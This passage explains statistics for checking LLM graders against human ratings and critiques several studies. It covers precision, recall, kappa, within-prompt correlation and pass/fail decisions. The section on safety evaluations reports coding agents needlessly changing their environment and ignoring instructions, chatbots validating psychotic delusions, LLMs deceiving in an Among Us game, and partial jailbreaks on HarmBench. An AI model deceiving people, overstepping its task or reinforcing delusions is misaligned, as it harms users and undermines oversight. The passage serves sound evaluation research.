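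Steering, however, improved the ranking of items, which such a baseline couldn't do. On the 11 sets with ordered scores, it raised the average Spearman's rho between the LLM's mean score and the average human score from 0.45 to 0.58. The best alternative that Lyu and colleagues tested on all 11 sets reached 0.47.

Better distributions can also reduce the number of human ratings needed. On two datasets, Lyu and colleagues combined the LLM's predictions with human ratings of 10% of the items to estimate a population average. With steering, the estimate was as precise as one made from 38% to 39% more human ratings and no LLM. The method needs human ratings for each criterion and access to the model's internal numbers. A correction trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others, and some predictions that had been accurate became worse.

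### The objection that a few ratings aren't a distribution

Many of these datasets have only three ratings per item. If people in general split evenly between 1 and 5 on an item, three raters will all give the same score a quarter of the time, and the item will look undisputed. The rest of the time, their ratings will split two to one.

An LLM that correctly predicted an even split would still have an average per-item cosine of 0.89 and an average Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.21 against such data. The distances in the table above therefore include some noise from the human ratings, and 0 isn't a realistic target.

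Collecting more ratings can change the most common answer. Lyu and colleagues cite ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other. In its two selected subsets, the majority label differed from the original label for 25% and 32% of the items.

One reply is that a researcher can evaluate an LLM's predictions without estimating each item's distribution accurately. Suppose a share q of all people would answer "yes" to an item and the LLM predicts a share p. If a random person's answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the expected squared error of the prediction is

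(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term comes from human disagreement and is the same for every LLM. So with enough items, the LLM with the lower average error has predictions closer to the true shares, even with one rating per item. The ranked probability score, which Lyu and colleagues use to train on ordered scores, applies the same idea to each possible cutoff on the scale.

With two ratings per item, the researcher can also estimate the second term, q(1 − q). Two random people disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the term averages half the rate of disagreement. If an LLM's average squared error is 0.20 and pairs of raters disagree on 30% of items, human disagreement accounts for 0.15 of the error. The remaining 0.05 corresponds to a typical gap of about 22 percentage points between the predicted and true shares. This estimate assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people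 whose opinions matter.

Another option is to smooth the human distributions. When training on unordered labels, Lyu and colleagues move each item's label shares part of the way towards the average for all the training items, so three identical labels no longer imply that everyone would agree. Smoothing reduces noise, but it also makes unusual items look more typical than they are.

Neither reply helps much in finding out which items people dispute, which requires more ratings per item. With six raters, as for the commit messages, an evenly split item looks unanimous only 3% of the time. Comparing one person with the median of the others also requires at least four raters to reduce noise effectively, according to He and colleagues. A researcher who can collect 300 ratings might therefore get two each for 150 items to measure average error, but six each for 50 items to study disagreement.

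## Checks of LLM graders in AI safety evaluations

Safety evaluations test whether an AI model deceives people, helps with dangerous requests or does things its user never asked for. Researchers often collect thousands of transcripts (records of what the model wrote and did) and have an LLM grader flag the bad ones. Usually, most transcripts contain nothing to flag, so the human and LLM histograms are both concentrated at "no problem". A grader that flags nothing can therefore reach high similarity, as a grader that always gives a 5 did on SummEval, while missing the rare cases the evaluation is meant to find.

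### Precision and recall

Suppose people read 1,000 transcripts and flag 20. An LLM grader also flags 20 but misses every one that people flagged. Each grader's histogram has 980 unflagged transcripts and 20 flagged ones, so the cosine similarity between the two histograms is 1. Raw agreement is 96%, because neither flagged the other 960 transcripts. Two unrelated graders who each flagged 2% would be expected to agree on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of transcripts, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is −0.02.

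A baseline grader that flags nothing has a cosine similarity of 980 ÷ √(980² + 20²), or 0.9998, and a raw agreement of 98%. The table also includes a third grader, which flags 50 transcripts, including 18 of the 20 that the human graders flagged. Precision is the share of the LLM's flags that the human graders also flagged, and recall is the share of the human graders' flags that the LLM found.

| LLM grader | Cosine | Raw agreement | Kappa | Precision | Recall |
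|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 20 others | 1 | 96% | −0.02 | 0% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0.9998 | 98% | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| Flags 50, including 18 of the 20 | 0.9995 | 96.6% | 0.50 | 36% | 90% |

The only useful grader has the lowest cosine. Kappa identifies it but doesn't show what kind of mistakes it makes. A cautious grader that flags just seven transcripts, all correctly, has a kappa of 0.51 and misses 13 of the 20 cases. F1, a common average of precision and recall, is also nearly the same for the two graders, at 0.51 and 0.52. If a person will review every flag, 32 false alarms are probably acceptable for finding 18 cases. If the researcher wants to know how common the behaviour is, neither grader is accurate, because the first gives a rate of 5% and the cautious one gives 0.7%, when the true rate is 2%.

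*Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Westminster City Council in London. In one test, eight LLMs marked which of 23 themes appeared in each of 721 survey responses. Most themes were absent from most responses. GPT-4o mini matched a human analyst on 86.5% of decisions, but its F1 score was 92% for absent themes and only 38% for present ones. Llama 3.1 8B found 82.5% of the themes the analyst had marked, but its precision was only 21.4%. The smallest model almost always answered "absent".

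Low precision can also mean that people missed cases. The analyst had to make 16,583 decisions, and several LLMs often marked the same theme where the analyst had not. Either the analyst overlooked those themes or the LLMs all tend to mark too many. Someone would have to recheck the responses to find out.

Random validation samples contain very few rare cases. At a rate of 2%, a sample of 200 transcripts has about four, and even if the LLM finds all four, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 40% to 100%. Having people check everything the LLM flagged and a random sample of the rest is more efficient. For the third grader, they could read the 50 flagged transcripts and 200 of the other 950. If they confirmed 18 of the flags and found nothing in the 200, the LLM could still have missed about 12 cases (the upper 95% limit), so its recall could be as low as 18 ÷ 30, or 60%.

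### High raw agreement with a kappa near zero

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are LLMs that edit files and run commands on their own. LLM graders checked the agents' runs for four kinds of misbehaviour. Three people labelled 200 runs for the same four kinds, and the majority vote set each label. The table gives the graders' raw agreement with these labels, then kappa.

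| LLM grader | Needless changes to the computing environment | Wasted computing resources | Not reading the right files | Not following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 |

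Do and colleagues attribute the near-zero kappas in the first two categories to the "prevalence paradox". When nearly every run has the same label, chance agreement is close to 100%, and a few disagreements can lower kappa to zero or below.

This is true, but it doesn't show that Claude and the people flagged the same runs. Agreement of 98% on 200 runs means four disagreements. If Claude and the people had flagged even one run in common, kappa would have been about 0.3, so a negative kappa means they flagged none in common.

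If all the figures describe the same 200 runs, only one set of counts fits them. The people flagged one run for changes to the environment and three for wasted resources. Gemini flagged 14 and 10, but none of the runs that the people flagged. DeepSeek flagged 105 runs for wasted resources, including two of the people's three. A grader that flagged nothing would have agreed with the people on 99.5% of runs for changes to the environment and 98.5% for wasted resources, more than any of the three LLMs did.

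One case and three cases are far too few to measure recall. With so few, a single run can move kappa from −0.01 to 0.3, so the kappa paradox is a fair warning here. The sample gives better evidence about false alarms, because the human graders confirmed none of Gemini's 14 environment flags, which suggests a precision below about 25%.

That matters because Do and colleagues used Gemini for their main results, including the finding that one agent needlessly changed its environment in 53% of runs on tasks that involved executing or testing code. Gemini's precision may well be higher on those runs if such changes are common there, but the validation doesn't show whether it is. It would be worth having people check a sample of that agent's flagged runs.

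Rarity doesn't obviously explain the low kappas in the other two categories. Gemini and Claude have similar average raw agreement, at 88.6% and 87.4%, but their average kappas are 0.30 and −0.02. Nearly all of the gap in kappa comes from reading files and following instructions. Judging by the graders' written reasoning, disagreements were concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs, so a validation sample should include plenty of long runs.

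### Agreement by criterion

An overall kappa can hide low agreement on the criterion that matters most. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots reply to people with psychosis, who may have delusions or hear voices. They rewrote 16 published case descriptions as messages from the patient and collected replies from four LLMs. With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion.

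Two people each judged all 64 replies on all seven criteria, or 448 judgements per person. The kappa between them was 0.80, and they resolved their disagreements by discussion to reach a consensus. Kappa with this consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, so adding two weaker graders didn't improve on the best one. Comparing 0.75 with 0.80 slightly favours Gemini, because its grades were compared with the consensus, while the two people's judgements were compared with each other.

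The results varied much more by criterion. On whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, Gemini's kappa was 1.00 and the majority vote's was 0.97. On whether the reply encouraged or embellished the delusion, the majority vote's kappa was only 0.34. Reese and colleagues think the second criterion is harder because it is more abstract. It is also central to the danger they describe. For example, when one user claimed to have magical powers and to be under attack by green shadows, Llama's reply recommended a protective barrier.

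With 64 replies, the interval around 0.34 is wide, roughly 0.1 to 0.6, and the replies aren't fully independent because there are four to each message. The separate kappas are still a better guide than the pooled one, which has the same weakness as the pooled correlations on SummEval. Suppose people answer "yes" 80% of the time on two of the criteria and 10% of the time on the other five. A baseline grader that always gives the most common answer for each criterion would have a pooled kappa of 0.69 but a kappa of 0 on each criterion.

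Reese and colleagues chose kappa over F1 because they expected "no" to be the more common answer and consider kappa more robust to that imbalance. But the coding-agent results show that kappa means little when there are few positive cases. A table of missed cases and false alarms for each criterion would be useful.

The study's two raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. Every message came from a user with symptoms of psychosis, so the results don't show how the graders would do on ordinary conversations, where precision could be much lower. For example, a grader that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% if half of the replies are harmful, but only 15% if 1% are.

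### Scores used as yes-or-no labels

*Among Us* is a game in which impostors try to kill the other players, called crewmates, without being found out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had LLMs play a text version with two impostors and five crewmates, to study how the models deceive when not explicitly asked to. GPT-4o mini rated each step of the game from 1 to 10 on lying, deception, awareness and planning.

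Very few of the scores were between 3 and 7. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso called the scores poorly calibrated for this reason, but concluded from manual inspection that they were correct as yes-or-no labels. They then used the labels as the ground truth for testing lie detectors that read a model's internal activity.

The gap in the middle makes the scores easier to use as labels, because any cutoff between 3 and 7 gives nearly the same result. Part of the gap may come from the rubric. For lying, a score of 1 or 2 means the player is telling the truth and a score of 3 to 5 means the player is not lying, so the rubric gave little basis for choosing between the two ranges. An average deception score, or a ranking of players by how deceptive they are, would therefore need a separate check.

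A clean gap in the scores also doesn't show that the steps are on the right side of it. Manual inspection can catch gross errors, but the paper doesn't report how many steps were inspected or how often the human and LLM grades agreed. If someone checked 30 steps and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. If the person checking could see the LLM's score, it may also have swayed their judgment.

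The most likely source of error is the player's role. The grader's prompt included it, along with the player's private reasoning, so an LLM could do well by calling impostors deceptive and crewmates honest. The grader rated some impostors as truthful, so its scores don't match the role completely. But if the labels depended partly on the role, a lie detector that only recognised impostors would also appear accurate. Some of the detectors did very well, including one that ranked a random deceptive step above a random honest one 99% of the time. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their detectors might be picking up words associated with the roles.

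A small blind check could address this by having people label impostor steps that the LLM rated honest and crewmate steps that it rated deceptive, without seeing its scores. Deception is common in this game, so enough examples should be much easier to find than in ordinary transcripts.

### Equal averages and small errors

At Westminster, Knights and colleagues also tested a chatbot that answers questions from the council's website. Two people and GPT-4.1 nano graded 118 conversations on seven criteria, four for quality and three for safety. On six of the seven, a regression found no significant difference between the human and LLM scores. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which showed that the data were 3.8 to 14.1 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

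This is better evidence than a nonsignificant result alone, but only about the overall level of the scores. The LLM that flags 20 wrong transcripts out of 1,000 would also pass such a test.

The seventh criterion was conciseness, scored from 1 to 3. The LLM never gave a 1 and favoured 2. Its scores were lower overall than the human graders' because it gave fewer 3s, and its odds of giving a higher rating were about a sixth of theirs. A grader can therefore be too harsh on average and still never give the failing score. A safety team that reviewed only the conversations this grader scored 1 would have nothing to review.

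Knights and colleagues then had the LLM grade all 865 conversations. Its median conciseness rating was the middle rating in the sample but the top rating in the full set. The sample may not have been typical, in which case an offset measured on it wouldn't apply to the full set. The LLM judged 98.6% of the full set free of unsafe replies. People could read all of the remaining 12 or so conversations, but that would reveal only false alarms, not missed cases.

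In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of setting up an LLM grader, using five LLMs and four sets of expert-graded texts. They measured the mean absolute error as a share of the grading scale. The simplest method, a single prompt containing the whole rubric, did best overall. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria or having software optimise the prompt generally made the grades worse.

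The single-prompt method cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline LLM graders. Those baselines used the same kind of prompt with different models, such as Prometheus, an older open model built for grading, so the reduction mostly shows the benefit of a stronger model. The evidence for preferring a simple method comes from the comparison between methods using the same model. In a small pilot on essays and biology answers, the best single-prompt grader did at least as well as three non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

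One of the four datasets was HarmBench, with 596 responses to requests for harmful behaviour such as cybercrime. Three people had each marked every response 0 or 1, and Dev and colleagues added the marks to get a scale from 0 to 3. They describe the middle scores as partial jailbreaks, meaning that the model partly complied with a harmful request. But a score of 1 only means that one of the three people thought the model had done what was asked. The response could be half-harmful, or it could be clearly harmful but misread by two people, and an LLM grading the degree of harm could reasonably score these two cases differently.

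When harm is rare, a grader can also have a small average error even if it misses every harmful response. If 20 of 1,000 responses deserve a 3 and the rest a 0, a grader that always gives a 0 has a normalised error of 2%. A grader that gives a 3 to all 20 harmful responses, but also to 40 harmless ones, has a larger error of 4%.

### Separating leniency from favouritism

Safety evaluations often compare several AI models, and a grader's biases matter most when they change the comparison. If people give models A and B average scores of 6 and 5, a lenient LLM grader might give them 8 and 7, which keeps the gap at one point. A grader that favours A might give them 8 and 5, which widens the gap to three points. This could happen if the grader belongs to the same model family as A.

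Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a regression model from the UK AI Security Institute that estimates both effects at once. In simplified form, it is

underlying score = overall average + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect

The grader effect is how much higher or lower the LLM grades than people do, and the last term measures whether a grader favours particular models. Estimated cutoffs turn the underlying score into a grade from 1 to 10, so the method doesn't assume that the steps on the scale are equal. Each effect has an uncertainty interval. Researchers can add other terms, such as answer length, and can treat several human graders as one group and several LLM graders as another.

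The effects are on a log-odds scale. For a yes-or-no flag, an offset of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which raises a flag rate of 50% to 73% but a rate of 2% only to about 5%.

Dubois and colleagues also use the model to explain poor agreement. In one of their examples, Krippendorff's alpha between the graders was below zero. The regression showed that the human graders were consistently more generous, with little sign that graders differed on particular questions. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers removed the estimated offsets. A researcher with this result could correct the offset instead of discarding the grader.

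All these examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works, not how biased real LLM graders are. The statistical model in that example also has no term for individual answers, so shuffling an LLM grader's scores among the 25 answers each AI model gave to a question would leave every estimate unchanged. Rare flags are a problem here too. With one or three cases, as in the coding-agent sample, the interval for favouritism would be too wide to be useful. For the LLM that flagged 20 wrong transcripts, the estimated offset would be zero, because it flagged the same number of transcripts as the people did.

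## Studies of decisions made from LLM scores

People usually collect LLM scores to decide things like which answer to show a user or which students pass. A few studies have tested those decisions directly, and their results can differ a lot from what a reader would expect from the agreement statistics.

### Choosing the best of four answers

A chatbot can write several answers to the same prompt (a user's question or request), have an LLM grader score them and show the user only the top one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Versions of Meta's Llama models supplied four answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores from an earlier project, and measured the quality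 of its choices by

recovery = (average quality of the LLM's picks − average of random picks) ÷ (average of the best answers − average of random picks)

Recovery is 0% for a grader that picks at random and 100% for one that always picks the best answer. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the answers, but its recovery was only 21%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, compared with 25% for a random pick.

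Landesberg calls the reference scores proxies for true quality. The study therefore shows how agreement with a reference relates to good choices, but it does not show how well GPT-5 agrees with human graders.

### Correlation between prompts and within prompts

The overall correlation depends both on how well the LLM identifies which prompts get good answers and on how well it identifies the best answer to a given prompt. Suppose a person and an LLM score four answers to each of two prompts.

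| Prompt | Person's scores | LLM's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7, 6 |
| Hard | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Over all eight answers, the histogram cosine is 1, Pearson's r is 0.67 and Spearman's rho is 0.52. The correlations are positive because both graders score every answer to the easy prompt above every answer to the hard one. But the LLM reverses the human order within each prompt, so it picks the worst answer for both prompts and recovery is −100%.

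To separate the two abilities, a researcher can subtract each prompt's average from its scores. The correlation between the remainders is the within-prompt correlation, which is −1 here. The correlation between the prompt averages is the between-prompt correlation, which is 1. Overall,

r = between-prompt r × √(Bₕ × Bₘ) + within-prompt r × √(Wₕ × Wₘ)

Bₕ and Bₘ are the shares of the variance in the human and LLM scores that lie between prompts, and Wₕ and Wₘ are the shares within prompts. In the example, five sixths of each grader's variance lies between prompts, so r is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

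In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores came from differences between prompts. The within-prompt correlation was 0.27, which by the formula contributed only about 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. With the same variance shares, a grader that ordered the prompts perfectly but scored the answers to each prompt at random would have an overall correlation of 0.77 and a recovery of 0%.

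Landesberg suggests that an overall correlation can be enough for comparing AI models instead of single answers. That isn't obvious when all the models answer the same prompts, because differences between prompts then cancel out of the comparison too.

### Ties, easy comparisons and the choice of grader

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. It gave equal scores to 66.5% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, compared with 16% for the reference scores. When answers tie for the top score, the choice between them is random.

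Showing GPT-5 two answers side by side reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61% on 7,000 pairs. But in a pilot on 40 prompts with four answers each, comparing every pair gave 69% recovery, compared with 80% from scoring the answers one at a time. That 80% is also nearly four times GPT-5's recovery in the main study, so recovery in one small test does not reliably predict recovery in another.

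Easy comparisons can make a grader look much better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, although GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four original answers. A validation set should therefore contain the kind of answers the grader will have to choose between in practice.

Similarly, rescaling the scores of five LLM graders without changing their order raised their overall correlations by about 23% on average, but recovery stayed almost the same. The next table shows the five graders' results on 500 prompts before rescaling.

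| LLM grader | Overall r | Within-prompt r | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Ranking these graders by overall correlation gives the same order as ranking them by recovery, so a researcher could have used it to choose the best grader. Ranking them by within-prompt correlation swaps Claude and GPT-4.1 mini. The overall correlation is less useful for predicting how good the choices will be on other material. On a set of 512 maths problems, where most of the variation lay within problems, it was only 0.38, but recovery was 30%.

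Landesberg estimates that a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 is needed to recover half of the possible gain. This is a rough guide, since the same estimates give 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, but GPT-5 recovered only 21% at 0.27.

### Whole exams and single questions

Correlations also tend to rise when researchers add up or average scores before comparing them. In *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024), seven LLMs took ten computer science exams from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Lecturers and several LLMs graded the answers. The best LLM grader, GPT-4V, had a correlation of 0.948 with the lecturers on whole-exam grades, which are the sums of the question grades. On single questions, the best correlations were a little above 0.7.

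Suppose a grader's scores have a correlation of 0.70 with lecturers' scores on single questions, the grader's errors are independent, and an exam has 15 questions. If half of the variance in the lecturers' scores comes from consistent differences between examinees, the correlation for whole exams is 0.94. If the examinees don't differ consistently, it stays at 0.70, because adding up the scores averages out real differences as well as errors.

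The examinees in SciEx differed a lot, with average grades from 21.5% to 59.4%. Students on the same course may be more alike, which would probably lower the correlation for whole exams. On single questions, GPT-4V's grades also correlated less with human grades for the strongest examinee, Claude 3 Opus (0.48), than for the weakest, Llava (0.81).

GPT-4V ranked the seven examinees in the same order as the lecturers, except that it swapped Mixtral and Qwen. A researcher could use such a grader to compare models, but a correlation of 0.7 is much weaker support for telling a student which answers were wrong. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may grade single questions better, but averaging affects their correlations in the same way.

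In a newer example, from the German law exam study, Nagl and colleagues compared their LLM grader's scores with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is to a reference solution. The correlation was 0.48 across single solutions, but the rank correlation was 0.83 across the average scores of 12 AI systems.

Landesberg reports an experiment in which averaging raised the correlation even more. The LLM grader gave a range of uncertainty with each score, and the width of that range had a correlation of 0.26 with how much a prompt would gain from consulting the reference scores. The correlation was 0.96 when Landesberg sorted the 500 prompts into five groups by width and averaged each group. A correlation near 0.95 therefore means little unless the reader knows how many scores went into each data point.

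### Pass or fail on German law exams

German law exams are graded from 0 to 18, and 4 is the lowest passing grade. In BenGER, the benchmark from the law exam study, a solution needs 50 of the rubric's 100 points to pass. Nagl and colleagues report several statistics for their main LLM grader, GPT-5.4-mini, and each can reveal a different problem.

| Statistic | Result | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
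| Difference in averages | 0.01 points | Grades too high or too low overall |
| Pearson's r | 0.76 | Disagreement about which solutions are better |
| Mean absolute error | 10.8 points | Large errors that cancel out in the average |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | Disagreement about which solutions pass |
| Intraclass correlation of the reviewers' average | 0.84 | Human grades too unreliable to serve as a standard |
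| Winning rate in the Alternative Annotator Test | 0.60 on human solutions, 0 on LLM solutions | Grades that match the reviewers less well than another reviewer's would |

Kappa for pass/fail decisions depends on the pass mark as well as the correlation. Suppose the human and LLM scores follow normal distributions with the same average and spread, and their correlation is 0.76. If half of the solutions pass, kappa is about 0.55 and raw agreement is 77%. If 90% pass, raw agreement rises to 90% but kappa falls to 0.47, and the LLM fails about half of the solutions that human graders fail.

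Leniency can lower kappa much further. The lenient LLM mentioned earlier ranked the AI systems much as the main grader did, but it passed 88% of their solutions, while the main grader passed 62%. With such different pass rates, kappa between their pass-or-fail decisions can't exceed 0.36.

Grading errors also change more pass/fail decisions when many scores are close to the pass mark. The LLM grader gave solutions by people working without AI an average of 50.0 points and passed 52% of them. Solutions by people working with AI averaged 65.7 points, and 88% passed. If the grader's errors are about the same size for both groups, it will make more wrong decisions about the people who worked without AI.

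The grader was more reliable for comparing the two groups. On average, it scored the solutions written with AI 15.7 points higher than the others, and human reviewers found a gap of about 14 points in a smaller sample.

Human decisions at the pass mark are uncertain too. Nagl and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 people graded the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.47 points apart on average, which is more than the 4 points needed to pass. With so many graders, though, the range is bound to be wide.

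Of the six LLMs that graded the exams, only GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed the Alternative Annotator Test on the human-written solutions, each beating three of the five reviewers. On the LLM-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the reviewers, which is a concern because BenGER's main purpose is to grade LLMs. But even a good grader might have failed, because a win requires a statistically significant result and each reviewer had graded an average of only nine LLM-written solutions. The passes are just as uncertain, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate runs from 0.15 to 0.95.

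### Lesson ratings and pupils' learning

Agreement with people is a useful test only if their judgements are related to the goal. Hardy and Kim tested whether they were, using mathematics lessons from four American school districts. They measured learning with a "value-added" estimate for each teacher, which shows how much the pupils' test scores improved over the year compared with what their earlier results and backgrounds would predict.

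As mentioned earlier, the LLMs that agreed more with trained observers didn't predict learning any better. This can happen even when agreement with observers is fairly high. Suppose an LLM's ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with the observers' ratings, which have a correlation of 0.2 with pupils' learning. The LLM's correlation with learning could be anything from −0.66 to 0.90. It would be 0.12 if the part of the LLM's ratings that can't be linearly predicted from the observers' ratings were unrelated to learning.

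Hardy and Kim tried two ways of combining LLMs, either giving more weight to those that did well on tests of teaching knowledge or using only the ratings on which three LLMs agreed. Neither helped, and both often made the ratings match learning less closely. This is probably because the LLMs made similar mistakes, since their ratings agreed more with one another than with the observers'.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found, using different material, that automatic graders agreed more with one another than with the human labels on criteria with ordered scores. Passing uncertain cases to a second grader improved the results by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader. Agreement among several LLMs is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

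Hardy and Kim also estimated how much of the variation in error came from the choice of LLM and prompt. The LLM alone accounted for about 7% and the prompt alone for about 2%, so changing either may not reduce error much. The estimate for the prompt is very uncertain, though, with an interval from 0% to 58%.

The value-added estimates are noisy and describe a teacher's whole year, while each LLM was given only part of one lesson, so even an excellent grader's ratings would correlate only weakly with them. The noise makes it hard to say how poor the LLMs' ratings were, but it doesn't explain why some LLMs that agreed more with the observers gave ratings that correlated less with pupils' learning, unless that was due to chance. Test scores also aren't the only goal of teaching. An observer who gives a high rating to a calm, friendly classroom may be right even if the pupils' maths results don't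 improve.

### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether LLMs choose the same projects as experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

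At first, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of choices between proposals, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident in their choice after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these choices, based on scores from people who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where another person had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The benchmark tests relatively clear choices, so these figures don't apply to proposals of similar quality.

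The best of the 19 LLMs, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the choices, and the others were all close to 50%. With only 92 pairs, each result has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If 19 graders chose by tossing coins, the best would probably score about 60% too. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and it improved by a similar amount when it scored the proposals one at a time, so luck may not fully explain its result.

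Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If that figure comes from the same set-up as the overall 60%, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which the proposals answered the same question. As in the best-of-four study, poor choices between direct alternatives would then not show in the overall figure.

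One cause seems to be that the LLMs gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although graders using the rubric were not supposed to focus on this. Removing the question from the prompt improved the LLMs' results on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but each scored close to 50% on the choices here. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

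The results are very different when LLMs are judged by the outcome of experiments instead of by expert opinion. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave LLMs eight AI research problems. Each LLM designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best LLM, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

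This doesn't contradict the TASTE results, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing between written proposals. To find out whether the researchers or the LLMs choose better proposals, someone would have to carry out both projects in each pair, and people might still disagree about which was more useful.
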